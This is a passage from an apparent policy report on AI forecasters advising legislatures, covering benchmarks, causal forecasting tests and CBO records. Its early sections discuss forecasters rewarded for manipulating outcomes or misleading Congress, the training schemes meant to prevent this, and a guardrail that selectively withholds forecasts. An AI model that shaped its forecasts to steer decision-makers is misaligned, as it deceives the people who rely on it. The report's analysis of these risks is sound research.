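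Oesterheld and colleagues simulated 948 cases with five possible outcomes and found that the score-maximising forecast was, on average, a distance of 0.10 from the true probabilities. For yes-or-no questions, they could design scoring rules that made this error as small as they liked, but only by making accuracy matter vastly more at some probabilities than at others. No rule can do this when there are three or more outcomes. Chan had already shown in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) that standard rules can reward manipulation, and proposed a class of rules that discourages it in a model with audits.

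Oesterheld and colleagues prefer a different training method that treats the distribution of outcomes as fixed while adjusting the forecast, so the forecaster gains nothing by influencing the outcome. This is similar to consequence-invariance, but a forecaster trained this way can still learn from the effects of earlier forecasts, which the Predictor can't do within a training run.

The Predictor would learn from its mistakes more slowly than an ordinary forecasting company's system. Suppose it forecasts that 18 of 20 large developers will comply with a cap, and a year later only 9 have. An ordinary company could use that error to retrain its system immediately. Bengio and colleagues would add the result to the training data only for a later run, as one more observation. In the meantime, a legislator could include the new figure in the question, which should improve the answer without changing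 what the Predictor has learned. If a full-scale run costs billions, as Bengio expects, the next one might not happen for a long time.

If the Predictor made an honest mistake and put the risk with a pause at 99%, Congress wouldn't pause. Later data might then never reveal the error, so even a new run might not correct it. Consequence-invariance removes the reward for misleading Congress about the pause, but it doesn't provide evidence about what a pause would have done.

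A legislature could also accidentally restore the bad incentive. Suppose it scored several AI forecasters on their predictions about the policies it adopted and kept using whichever had the best record. In the earlier example, a system that was wrongly pessimistic about pauses would beat one that was right if the legislature acted on its forecast. The legislature would then be selecting for the same error that the training rules were meant to prevent, even if every system was honest.

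### Forecasting a world in which nobody reads the forecast

Armstrong and O'Rourke proposed an older solution, the counterfactual oracle. Usually people read the oracle's answer, and the oracle gets no reward. Occasionally, at random, the answer is hidden from everyone, and an automated judge waits for the outcome and scores the answer against it. Because only unread answers can earn a reward, the oracle does best by predicting what would happen if nobody read its answer.

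In one experiment, a small neural network predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies, and publishing a forecast changed the profit. For example, a company on course for a profit of 6 would make 7.8 if a forecast of 6 was published. The network predicted what each profit would be without publication, so its error fell to zero only on unpublished forecasts.

If Congress would do nothing without a forecast, a counterfactual oracle would put the risk in the compute-cap example at 15%. Congress would read this and pass the cap, making the forecast wrong, which is a good result for a warning. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) also argues that people who ask about future risks want self-defeating predictions. Its version of the oracle hides answers only in an imagined world the system uses for planning, so nobody has to discard a real forecast.

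Congress can't learn from the 15% whether a cap would help. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn that asking their oracle whether a medical treatment works is useful only if somebody tests the treatment when the oracle's answer is hidden. To train the oracle on pauses, Congress would sometimes have to impose a pause without reading the forecast, then wait years for the result. Congress also couldn't ask a second oracle the same question in the meantime, because the first would then be predicting a world influenced by the second.

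The Predictor avoids these requirements by calculating the effect of a pause from its causal models. But its forecasts are only as good as those models, whereas the counterfactual oracle learns from real outcomes.

### Choosing between forecasts that would both be right

Some questions have more than one stable answer. Oesterheld and colleagues give the example of a newspaper whose AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, and its readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. With the formula they chose for how readers react, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each be correct once published.

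A joint pause by the United States and China could work the same way. Suppose both governments keep racing if the published chance of a joint pause is below 50%, which makes the true chance 10%. If the published chance is 50% or higher, both start preparing to pause, and the true chance is 70%. Forecasts of 10% and 70% would both be accurate. A forecaster trained to minimise its Brier score would publish 10%, because its expected score would be 0.09 instead of 0.21, and this would make the pause less likely.

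Consequence-invariant training gives the Predictor no reward for preferring either forecast, so something else has to determine which one to publish. Bengio and colleagues assign this choice to the Scaffold, which must follow explicit, audited criteria. One criterion they suggest is to choose the forecast that leads to the lower probability of a harmful event. People have to define that event, and the paper calls this a normative decision.

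How the developers define harm could determine whether the system promotes a pause. If they count only disasters caused by AI, and a pause makes one less likely, the Scaffold will publish 70%. If they also count deaths caused by delays to medical research during a pause, the Scaffold may publish 10%, even though the Predictor's beliefs haven't changed. An opponent of the pause could accept every probability the system gives and still object to which one the Scaffold publishes. An audit would show that the Scaffold had followed its criteria, but not that the criteria were right. When a forecast affects national policy, there is a strong case for having elected representatives set the criteria instead of LawZero's engineers.

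The system could publish both forecasts and explain that the result depends on which one people believe. This would be more open, but it would have its own effects, which the Predictor would need to account for. Congress might do better to ask how likely China is to pause if the United States does and if it doesn't, since Congress has some control over whether the United States pauses.

### Withholding the forecast

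The Scaffold can also return "noprediction" instead of a forecast, which it does if the guardrail estimates that releasing the forecast would increase the odds of the harmful event by more than a set amount. LawZero gives the example of a user who asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin, and withholding the answer is clearly sensible in that case.

The same rule could bias advice about legislation. Suppose Congress would pass an expensive cap if it saw no forecast, and the cap would cut the risk of an AI disaster from 15% to 10%. After reading an accurate forecast, members decide that a 5-point reduction isn't worth the cost and reject the cap. Publishing the forecast has therefore raised the risk from 10% to 15%, a 59% increase in the odds. A strict guardrail would withhold this forecast but release one that persuaded Congress to pass a cap. Legislators would then see evidence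 for regulation more often than evidence against it, even if every published number was accurate. A member who knew the rule could also guess that a missing forecast was unfavourable to the cap.

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that cases where not answering is itself risky need separate analysis. For policy advice, the guardrail could be changed to ignore any harm that would occur only through the legislature's own vote. It could still block a forecast that would help someone make a toxin, and members would be free to reject a cap after seeing its predicted effects.

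## How AI forecasters score on conditional and causal questions

All the tests so far are of ordinary language models, which are imperfect proxies for a Scientist AI. Their developers trained them partly on human approval, which LawZero wants to avoid, and most of the forecasting systems search the web before they answer. If they forecast something well, the necessary information is available and a machine can use it. Their failures are harder to interpret, because a Predictor trained differently might not have them.

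The best AI forecasters now match top human forecasters on ordinary questions about the next few weeks or months. They have a shorter and much weaker record on questions about what effect a change would have.

### Ordinary questions

The best-known comparison is ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs. It issues a new round of 500 yes-or-no questions every two weeks, according to *How well can large language models predict the future?* by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger (2025). Software generates half of them from published data, such as whether the Philippines will have more riots than its recent average. The other half come from prediction platforms, such as whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030.

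In October 2025 the institute's superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts, had a Brier score of 0.081, and the best model, GPT-4.5, had 0.101. Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. Bastani and colleagues extended the trend and expected the models to match the superforecasters in November 2026.

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's p-value was 0.41, which means that if its system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least as large about 41% of the time. The figures for xAI and Google DeepMind were between 14% and 16%. Failing to find a difference doesn't prove that there is none, and the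 institute describes the results as parity, not a win for AI.

The forecasting platform Metaculus runs two other contests. In one, the Metaculus Cup, people and AIs compete on about fifty questions a season, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. De Neufville reported in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that on 20 August 2026 a bot was leading the summer cup and AI agents held five of the top ten places. AI systems finished the cup in first and second place, according to AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026).

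In the other contest, FutureEval, Metaculus compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. A score of zero means that the teams did equally well, and a negative score means that the bots lost. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the whole series:

| Season | Bots' score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
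| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer gap is far too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.935). Individually, four of the ten professionals still beat every bot. The bot team's score also depends on which bots are included. It fell to −12.08 when Wilson pooled all 274, so a legislature that picked an off-the-shelf AI forecaster couldn't assume it had a good one.

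Almost all of this evidence concerns the near future. ForecastBench includes questions that run for up to ten years, but the forecasting company Good Judgment pointed out in *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* that most of the questions resolved so far are short-term. A question about a compute cap, by contrast, might run until 2032.

### Copying the market

In the market half of ForecastBench, entrants to the main contest see the prediction platform's price when they forecast, and some models just repeat it. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated with the prices at 0.994 and matched them exactly on 26 of 122 questions.

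Good Judgment's *Not So Fast*, a reply to the parity announcement, objects that nobody has checked whether the new leaders are forecasting independently or copying market prices. Good Judgment sells human superforecasts, so it has a stake in the answer. It also objects that the superforecasters forecast only once, in July 2024, and worked largely alone, although research shows that they do better in teams. The institute acknowledges that its comparison with 2024 gets less reliable over time, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

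Good Judgment cites a Financial Times test on US Federal Reserve interest-rate decisions. An AI system matched the market, and its written reasoning showed that it relied heavily on market-based trackers. Good Judgment says Superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions.

In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) used 423,396 resolved market forecasts to measure what entrants had added to the market price. Of 527 entries, 442 scored significantly worse than the price they had seen, and none demonstrably beat it after Dominus corrected for the number of entries tested. Cassi's system and the superforecasters, who had also seen the prices, came closest. So copying the price doesn't explain why Cassi's system did as well as the superforecasters, but much of the accuracy of both comes from the market.

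For legislation, the more worrying figure is how the models do without a price. The institute runs its own basic models on identical questions with and without one. Dominus reports the results on a scale where 50 is the score for always answering 50% and 100 is perfect foresight:

| Forecaster | Score on market questions |
|---|---|
| Basic models without the price | 51.5 |
| Basic models with the price | 68.1 |
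| Anyone who simply submits the price shown | 70.9 |

These models can't search for news, so a system like Cassi's would probably do much better than 51.5 without a market price. No one has published that comparison for the leading systems, though. It's the one that matters for a compute cap, because a committee has no reliable market price for the risk of disaster under a cap that nobody has tried.

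### Adding an "if"

The institute also tested AIs on conditional questions, such as how likely a stock market crash is if the Democrats win the next election. Alexander said in November 2026 that the test took place about a year earlier and that the AIs did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. They seemed not to fully understand what a conditional question was. Alexander gives no scores, so the size of the gap is unclear.

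Models have improved a lot since then. The forecasting experts Alexander spoke to expect skill at conditional questions to rise gradually rather than jump once a model learns the concept. They wouldn't guess whether current systems are better or worse than an average smart person, but thought the systems were still worse than top superforecasters. The institute is working on a new benchmark that should give a better answer within months. Several forecasting companies already offer conditional forecasts to their customers.

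Real events supply few test questions, because nobody can score a forecast of a law's effects unless the law passes. Opus 5 gave a pause a 1.5% chance. If 200 proposed laws each had that chance, only about three would pass. A benchmark built from real events will mostly contain conditions that were likely to be met.

### Changing one thing in a copied game

A simulated world removes this difficulty because researchers can run it twice. Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026), in *ForecastBench-Sim*, use Freeciv, a free strategy game modelled on Civilization, in which computer-controlled civilizations found cities, discover technologies and fight. The test of causal forecasting works as follows:

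1. The computer plays a game up to turn 60, and the researchers save it.
2. The forecaster receives a written report on the world at that point, with maps and a history of each civilization. It can't see the game itself.
3. The forecaster answers questions about later turns, such as whether a civilization's treasury will exceed a certain amount.
4. The researchers copy the saved game and change one thing. They either switch a civilization's government to Republic or add 500 gold to its treasury.
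5. The forecaster learns of the change and answers the same questions again.
6. The computer plays on from the changed copy, and the researchers score the forecasts against what happens there.

This is a forecast of P(Y | do(X)) in the strict sense, because the researchers impose the change.

The main run, which had no interventions, covered 11 worlds, with 4,655 yes-or-no questions and 2,310 numeric questions about dates 30 to 210 turns ahead. The models could read the reports almost perfectly but weren't good at forecasting from them. Nine models have complete results, and their average Brier scores ranged from 0.220 for GPT-5.1 to 0.313 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Answering 50% to everything would have scored 0.25. The average for the nine was 0.205 at 30 turns ahead and 0.264 at 210 turns, which is worse than answering 50% to everything. All nine date from 2025 or earlier, and current models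 may do better.

For the causal questions, Lee and colleagues report an "intervention gain". It compares the forecast a model made before learning of the change with the one it made afterwards, both judged by what happened in the changed world. In terms of Brier scores:

gain = score of the original forecast − score of the updated forecast

Suppose a model gives a 40% chance that a civilization will have more than 25 cities by turn 240, and raises this to 55% on learning that the government is now a Republic. If the civilization does pass 25 cities in the changed game, the gain is:

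(0.40 − 1)² − (0.55 − 1)² = 0.36 − 0.2025 = 0.1575

Information about the intervention improved all nine models' forecasts of what followed, on average, for both changes. The average gains ranged from 0.029 to 0.057 for the Republic and from 0.013 to 0.062 for the gold.

But a positive gain doesn't show that a model has estimated the size of the effect correctly, or even that there is an effect. For example, the treasury might pass the threshold 60% of the time whether or not anyone adds gold. A model that forecasts 40% at first, then 50% on the assumption that extra gold helps, would improve its expected Brier score from 0.28 to 0.25. This gain of 0.03 is within the range that the nine models achieved, even though the gold had no effect.

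A more useful test would score forecasts of the difference between the two branches. Lee and colleagues suggest replaying each world many times with different random events, then scoring forecasts against how often the outcome occurs. If testers did this with and without the Republic, they could measure how much the switch raises the chance of 25 cities and check a model's claim that it adds 15 percentage points.

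### A placebo and a puzzling score

The positive gains could have come from the wording of the questions, since a model might answer differently whenever a question contains an "if". To check this, Lee and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.5, which isn't one of the nine models, on questions that replaced the real intervention with a placebo, a condition that changes nothing.

| Question put to Opus 4.5 | Brier score |
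|---|---|
| No condition | 0.169 |
| Placebo condition | 0.165 |
| Government switched to Republic | 0.360 |

The placebo made almost no difference, so Opus 4.5 was reacting to the Republic rather than to the word "if". The reaction wasn't necessarily a good one, since a score of 0.360 is more than twice as bad as 0.169 and worse than the 0.25 for always answering 50%.

The paper doesn't say which version of the game each figure comes from, so it's unclear how bad this result is. If the 0.169 comes from the original game and the 0.360 from the changed one, the changed game may have been harder to predict. Opus 4.5's original forecasts might have scored, say, 0.40 in the changed game, in which case learning about the Republic helped. If both figures come from the changed game, Opus 4.5 would have done better to ignore the Republic, unlike the nine other models. In either case, the placebo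 result is good evidence that the model noticed the intervention, but not that it understood the consequences.

Lee and colleagues call the intervention runs demonstrations, not a fully powered benchmark. Two changes to a game are a very small sample of possible policies. The game also has fixed rules and computer opponents that don't adapt as people would. Freeciv's rules are public, so a model's training data may have included what a Republic does, while no such manual exists for a compute cap. The human pilot, with ten participants and 24 questions, didn't include interventions, so there is no human score to compare with the models' causal forecasts.

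Lee and colleagues plan to collect many games in which events happen without anyone imposing them, but they haven't released any yet. These games would be a particularly helpful addition to the benchmark because testers could ask the same model about civilizations that became Republics on their own and about civilizations whose government the researchers switched. If rich civilizations are more likely to choose a Republic, the correct answers will differ, and a model that gives the same answer to both questions fails to distinguish P(Y | X) from P(Y | do(X)).

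Alexander argues that the real world is harder to forecast than Freeciv, but that the drop in scores from ordinary to conditional to causal questions may be similar in both. This is plausible for errors of logic, such as treating an imposed change as evidence, but less so for errors about how the world works, because knowing the effects of a Republic in Freeciv doesn't help predict how a Chinese AI company would respond to an American licence.

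The AI forecasters also greatly underestimated how often civilizations would collapse in the simulated games. In *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026), a companion study of the questions with numerical answers, they had to name an amount that a treasury had only a 10% chance of falling below. At 180 to 210 turns ahead, about half of the treasuries fell below it. If an AI made the same mistake about the real world, it would greatly underestimate the risk of catastrophe both with a pause and without one.

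### Forecasts that have to add up

Some mistakes are visible before the outcome is known. Suppose an AI forecaster puts the risk of a disaster at 4% if Congress passes a cap and 12% if it doesn't, and in a separate conversation puts the overall risk at 14%. The overall risk must be an average of 4% and 12%, weighted by the cap's chance of passing, so it can't exceed 12%.

Statisticians describe this in terms of betting. Imagine a gambler who can buy or sell bets at the forecaster's own probabilities. Each bet pays a dollar if there is a disaster, and a bet that depends on the cap gets a refund if its condition isn't met. The gambler sells the overall bet and buys the other two:

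| | Congress passes the cap | Congress doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Sells the overall bet | +14 cents | +14 cents |
| Buys the bet with the cap | −4 cents | refund |
| Buys the bet without the cap | refund | −12 cents |
| Profit | 10 cents | 2 cents |

If a disaster happens, the gambler owes a dollar on the first bet and collects a dollar on whichever of the others still counts, so the profit is the same with or without a disaster. A set of bets that makes money whatever happens is called a Dutch book, and one exists exactly when the probabilities are inconsistent.

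Andrews and Sarkar (2026) used this idea in *Dutch Books for Language Models* to test 15 models on questions about future share prices, mostly asking each question in a separate session. In one especially bad example, a model gave a 40% chance to a small fall, 38.33% to a small rise, and 81.67% to one or the other, though the first two add up to only 78.33%. The average guaranteed profit from betting against a model ranged from about 0.2 cents per dollar staked for the most consistent model to 20 cents for the least.

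Two of the findings are bad news for policy forecasts. Models were less consistent when the questions linked several events, such as the prices of two shares, and forecasts about a law link many events. Irrelevant details in the prompt could also make the inconsistency ten times worse, and a committee's question would probably come with pages of testimony, some of it irrelevant.

The more consistent models also tended to be more accurate, so the consistency test is a useful first filter. But Andrews and Sarkar point out that someone can be perfectly consistent while being certain of a single absurd outcome.

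Making a model more consistent doesn't reliably make it more accurate either. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) tried several ways of repairing GPT-5.1's forecasts on ForecastBench questions. A language model with no special training removed all the inconsistencies of the kinds they compared when it reconciled related forecasts, but the Brier score got 4% worse. A small model they trained to weigh the reasoning behind each forecast left some inconsistency but improved the Brier score by 9.3%. Without access to the reasoning, the improvement was only 2.7%.

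There is also a trap in applying the cap test to causal forecasts, because correct ones can fail it. The commuter who takes a taxi only after oversleeping had causal forecasts of 7% for the taxi and 18% for the bus. They take the taxi on 10% of mornings, and the weighted average is:

0.1 × 7% + 0.9 × 18% = 16.9%

Yet the commuter is late on only 13% of mornings. The causal figures are right, but they describe mornings when someone else picks the transport, so they need not average out to the commuter's lateness rate when the commuter picks. A tester who overlooked this would penalise a forecaster for answering the causal question correctly. Other checks still apply to causal forecasts. For example, with the cap imposed, the chance of an incident that kills a million people can't be higher than the chance of one that kills a thousand.

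### Knowing what a forecast depends on

A committee that receives a forecast will want to know which assumptions it depends on. Building causal forecasts out of conditional ones also requires listing in advance the variables that matter. Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, tested whether language models can predict their own cruxes, meaning the factual questions on which repeated runs of the same forecast disagree and which could change the answer.

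One study compared the cruxes a model predicted with the ones that separated its actual forecasts, using 59 college basketball games, each forecast nine times, and 15 Metaculus events, each forecast about 30 times. The two lists of cruxes overlapped less than if they had been combined and split at random. For one game, the predicted cruxes included whether free throws would be decisive, but the forecasts disagreed about things like how many turnovers a team had forced in an earlier game.

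Lack of information doesn't explain the basketball result, because the model making the list had every scouting report used in the forecasts. Most of the models were small, and a stronger one might predict its own behavior better. But Reber and colleagues report that the strongest model scored only 0.016 bits of information on CruxBench, a separate test of whether the answers to a model's chosen questions move prediction markets. A baseline that picked times at random scored 0.007.

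Running the forecast several times and comparing the reasoning is a better way to find cruxes than asking for them in advance. In the basketball test, five runs revealed 61% of the cruxes found across all nine. A legislature could reasonably ask for many independent runs on any important bill, along with a list of where they differed. The list would show what the forecaster is unsure about, but not an assumption it makes in every run.

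### Taking leaders at their word

The effect of a law depends on what politicians, officials and company executives do after it passes. *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* (Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues at FutureSearch, 2026) tests how well AI agents predict what such people will do. It uses 1,417 questions from late 2025, about a third of them on regulation and government policy.

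The agents forecast questions whose outcomes were already known, using a frozen collection of web pages from before each outcome. Later information can leak into tests like this and make them unreliable, which is why a Metaculus review, *AI forecasting in 2026*, is skeptical of claims of superforecaster parity that rest on them. FutureSearch's frozen collection is a sensible precaution, and the researchers avoided models trained on later data. They noticed that Claude Opus 4.7, which had a later cutoff, seemed to know things it shouldn't have.

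The best single-model agent used Claude Opus 4.6 and had a Brier score of 0.131. Human experts examined 130 of its worst forecasts and judged most of them still high-quality, but found significant errors of strategic reasoning in 24. Common mistakes were misjudging leaders' incentives and whether leaders would do what they had announced.

One question was whether a Nigerian university staff union would call a nationwide strike of at least seven days before the end of 2025. Its president had said that after a two-week warning strike there would be "no going back". Opus 4.6 treated this as a commitment and put the chance of the longer strike at 72%, then at 75% when the researchers ran it again. But at the same press conference the union had said it would meet later to decide. A stronger system built by FutureSearch gave 30%, partly because negotiators had made progress on five of the union's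 seven demands. The union called off the warning strike early, signed an agreement in December and never held the longer strike.

Arguments about AI regulation contain many statements like the union president's. If a company threatens to leave the country over an agent licence, a forecaster who believes it will overestimate how much work moves abroad. If a minister in another country promises to join a pause, a forecaster who believes the promise will underestimate it. In both cases the mistake affects the forecast with the law much more than the forecast without it, so it distorts the estimated effect of the law.

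Liptay and colleagues also found that the agent sometimes relied too heavily on how often something had happened before, even when the process behind it had been disrupted. This error is especially relevant to laws, because a new law is meant to disrupt the process. For example, past rates of incidents with unlicensed agents are a reasonable guide to future rates, but a much worse one if a new law requires a licence.

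These 24 errors are a small fraction of the 1,417 forecasts, and the researchers found them by searching the failures, so they don't show that AI agents usually misjudge leaders. The FutureSearch system's score of 0.119 shows that some of the weakness can be fixed. Its written reasoning was far more likely than Opus 4.6's to emphasize how the forecast could be wrong.

### Underestimating AI progress

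Every forecast about a cap, a licence or a pause also depends on how fast AI would otherwise improve, and forecasters have a poor record on this. In 2022, 169 superforecasters and subject experts estimated the risks facing humanity for the Forecasting Research Institute. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* later checked 38 of their shorter-term forecasts and found that the two groups were about equally accurate overall.

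The experts and the superforecasters both underestimated how well AI models would do by June 2025 on three standard tests, covering mathematics, general knowledge and reading long texts. The experts had given the actual results probabilities of 21.4%, 25% and 43.5%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute, and the superforecasters underestimated progress even more. Three surprises of this size could be bad luck, particularly because the same general progress contributed to all of them.

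Alexander writes that the top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics, by the end of the year. AI had done so by November. Even a perfect forecaster will sometimes see a 5% event happen, but they would overestimate progress about as often as they underestimated it. Some experts, however, don't think AI forecasts have a special problem.

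This bias doesn't cancel out when a legislator compares the forecast with a law to the forecast without it. Suppose that dangerous AI agents, once they exist, bring a 1% risk of disaster each year, and that a licence halves this from the start of 2029. A forecaster expects the agents to arrive at the start of 2030, but they really arrive at the start of 2027. Adding up the yearly risks gives:

| Risk by the end of 2032 | Without the licence | With the licence |
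|---|---|---|
| Forecast (agents arrive in 2030) | 3% | 1.5% |
| Reality (agents arrive in 2027) | 6% | 4% |

The forecaster understates the risk in both columns. The forecaster also gives the legislator a forecast that the licence will halve the risk, but the licence will cut the risk by only a third, because it starts two years after the agents do. Starting the licence two years earlier would lower the risk from 4% to 3%, but on the forecaster's timetable the earlier start would make no difference.

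## How forecasts compare with the results of policies that were tried

If somebody tries a policy in a way that reveals its effect, researchers can compare that effect with what forecasters predicted. This comparison is more informative than a strategy game because real people and companies respond to the policy. AI models predict effects well when the policy is small enough to test in a randomised experiment. Official forecasters have a mixed record on national laws, partly because researchers often cannot tell afterwards what effect a law had.

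### Predicting randomised experiments

In a randomised experiment, people are assigned to groups at random, so a difference between the groups too large to be luck must come from the policy. In the best-known early test of AI forecasts, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (2024), Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues had GPT-4 simulate how Americans would respond in 70 survey experiments, then compared the simulated answers between groups to predict each effect. Over 476 effects, the correlation between predicted and real effects was 0.85 (1 would be perfect), at least as high as human forecasters achieved.

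Forecasts can correlate highly with results and still be far off on the size of effects. If three policies have effects of 1, 2 and 3 percentage points and a forecaster predicts 2, 4 and 6, the correlation is perfect but every forecast is twice the actual effect. GPT-4 systematically overestimated effects, although its predictions correlated strongly even with results that were unpublished when its training data ended. Such forecasts might be good enough to rank three bills, but not to decide whether a compute cap is worth its cost, because that depends on the size of the effect.

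Field experiments measure what people do, rather than what they say in a survey. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) tested an automated forecaster on 276 field experiments from well-known economics papers. The forecaster was right 78% of the time, but it was less accurate on complex social issues such as ethnicity and social norms. Published papers like these may have been in the model's training data, though, so it could be recalling some of the results.

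Telling a model to ignore what it learned in training doesn't reliably solve this problem. In *Fake Date Tests*, Eliseev and Seleznev (2026) gave language models economic statistics from, for example, 2005 and told them to use no other information from after 2002. They then asked for the same forecast with the same statistics, but changed the stated date to one long after the models' release. A model that followed the instruction would give the same answers both times, and none of the models they tested did.

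Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, used a more reliable method. Economists often register a plan for an experiment before running it. Vivalt gave six models the plans for experiments whose results came out after the models' training data ended, and asked them to predict the size of each effect without searching the web. Vivalt also excluded papers whose findings had already appeared in talks, abstracts or the news. The models recognised some results from the excluded papers, but reported recognising none from the papers that remained.

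The final sample had 1,459 effects from 36 papers. The newest model, GPT-6 Astra, was eligible for 862 of them, and its median error was 0.053 standard deviations. For a yes-or-no outcome that happens half the time, that error equals about 2.7 percentage points.

This sounds more impressive than it is, because most of the real effects were small and a forecaster who always said "no effect" would often have been close. The average squared error is a fairer comparison:

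| Forecast | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.021 |
| Average effect in the other papers | 0.035 |
| Always zero | 0.040 |

Astra's error was 39% lower than the error from always predicting the average and 47% lower than the error from always predicting zero, so it was using the details of each experiment. The models' uncertainty estimates were also fairly accurate. For five of the six models, the ranges meant to contain the result 80% of the time did so between 75% and 83% of the time. Errors were generally larger when the ranges were wider. Bengio expects the Predictor to attach an interval like this to each forecast, and ordinary models can already do this reasonably well for experiments.

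The effects of a bill would be harder to forecast than the results of these plans, which described who would get what and how the researchers would measure the result. Forecasts tended to be more accurate when the plan was longer, and a bill that leaves its main rules to officials is more like a short plan. Vivalt could also score only about a tenth of the 14,103 questions she started with, mostly because the papers didn't report a result that clearly matched. If the missing outcomes were harder to predict, the scores overstate how accurate the forecasts were.

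### Why experts expect too much

Human experts overestimate effects too. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2020) collected 126 randomised trials by two American "nudge units", teams that help governments change people's behaviour with things like reminders and simpler letters. The trials covered 23 million people. On average, a nudge raised the share of people who did what the government wanted by 1.4 percentage points, from about 17%.

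The median forecast was 4 percentage points. An official who relied on it when sending a letter to a million people would expect the nudge to produce 40,000 extra responses, but would get about 14,000. People who worked on nudges professionally were much closer, with a median forecast of 1.95 percentage points.

The other forecasters had probably learned about nudges from academic journals, where the average effect was 8.7 points. Researchers rarely publish disappointing trials. DellaVigna and Linos estimate that a trial with no statistically significant result had about a 10% chance of reaching publication. Suppose that 20 of 100 trials find an average effect of 8 points and the other 80 average zero, so the true average is 1.6. If all 20 successes reach publication but only 8 of the failures do, the published average is:

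(20 × 8 + 8 × 0) / 28 = 5.7

In the 2022 version of their paper, DellaVigna and Linos estimate that selective publication explains about 70% of the gap between the effects reported in journals and those reported by nudge units. Selective publication was worse because many of the published trials were small.

An AI trained on the journals could make the same mistake. Scientist AI would record each paper as a claim by its authors, but that corrects the bias only if it also estimates how many failed trials went unpublished. The same problem could arise with AI safeguards, since a company that tests ten of them can choose which results to release.

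DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025), in *Forecasting Social Science*, found the same optimism in a broader collection of 100 research projects with 53,298 forecasts. The average forecast was still a good guide to which effects would be larger. Specialists in a field were no more accurate than other forecasters, and more confident forecasters tended to be less accurate. A committee may therefore be mistaken to give the most weight to its most confident specialist witness.

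### Forecasting the cost of a law

Nudges are much simpler than national laws. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which forecasts the budget for Congress, has to estimate the cost of nearly every bill that a full committee approves. CBO's *Testimony on the Congressional Budget Office’s Baseline Projections and Cost Estimates* defines this cost against "what would occur if the proposal was not enacted", so CBO is forecasting a causal effect. It publishes a single figure from the middle of the likely range. For taxes and mandatory spending, it usually looks ten years ahead.

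The baseline is the forecast without the bill, and it assumes that current law continues. In January 2025, CBO projected $76 billion of customs revenue for that fiscal year, based on the tariffs then in force. The new administration raised tariffs, and the government collected $195 billion (CBO 2026). The difference came from the change in policy, which CBO doesn't try to predict, and not from misjudging how much the old tariffs would raise.

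An AI predictor could adopt the same convention for a pause. FutureSearch's decision forecasts would instead include the chance that Congress passes a pause later, so the two methods could produce different forecasts for the same bill without either being wrong.

Even for forecasts made a few months before the fiscal year starts, CBO reports an average error of about 6% for revenue and 3% for spending over the past few decades. Before measuring the error, CBO updates the old baseline with its own estimates of the effects of any laws passed since, so the figures combine errors about the economy with errors about what those laws did.

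When a forecast is wrong, it can be impossible to tell whether the error was in the baseline or in the estimated effect of the policy. Suppose CBO forecasts that a programme will cost $100 billion without a bill and $110 billion with it. The bill passes and the programme costs $120 billion. The accounts are consistent with two explanations. The programme might have cost $110 billion without the bill, in which case CBO was right that the bill would add $10 billion. Or it might have cost $100 billion without the bill, in which case the bill added $20 billion, twice what CBO estimated.

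#### The Affordable Care Act

The 2010 Affordable Care Act, which extended public health insurance and subsidised private cover, is one of the better-documented cases. CBO and Congress's tax forecasters later checked their projections of the subsidies that they could identify in the records:

| Date of projection | Subsidies in 2014 and 2015 | Subsidies in 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| March 2010 | 14% too high | 43% too high |
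| May 2013 | 14% too low | 29% too high |

The 2010 projection of what the government would spend on these subsidies in 2016 was 43% too high. The later projection was still 29% too high, even though it was made after a 2012 Supreme Court ruling that let states opt out of part of the law. CBO attributes most of the errors to the economy and to how people and employers responded, and less to court rulings and later policy changes. Other organisations' 2010 estimates were, on average, about as inaccurate for 2016 and less accurate for 2014 and 2015.

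Blase (2015), in *Downgrading the Affordable Care Act*, traces part of the forecasting error to the new insurance marketplaces. The 2010 projections of 2016 customers were about 10 million higher than analysts' projections in late 2015. The biggest error was in the number of people who would buy insurance through the marketplaces without a subsidy. Forecasts of an agent licence's effects would similarly depend on guesses about how many companies would apply for one, stop using agents or ignore the law.

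CBO did better on the share of people under 65 who would have insurance. It projected 92% for 2016 in its first estimate and 89% in the later one, and the actual figure was 90%. That was seven points higher than in 2013, before the main changes took effect, but the law didn't necessarily cause the whole increase. If an improving economy would have raised coverage from 83% to 85% without the law, the law added five points. A forecast of coverage can therefore be close even when the forecast of the law's effect is wrong.

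CBO also can't say whether its original deficit forecast was right. The law changed existing programmes and taxes, and the records don't show what those would have cost without it. They also don't show which new enrollees joined because of the law, among those who were already eligible for public insurance.

#### Laws without a precedent

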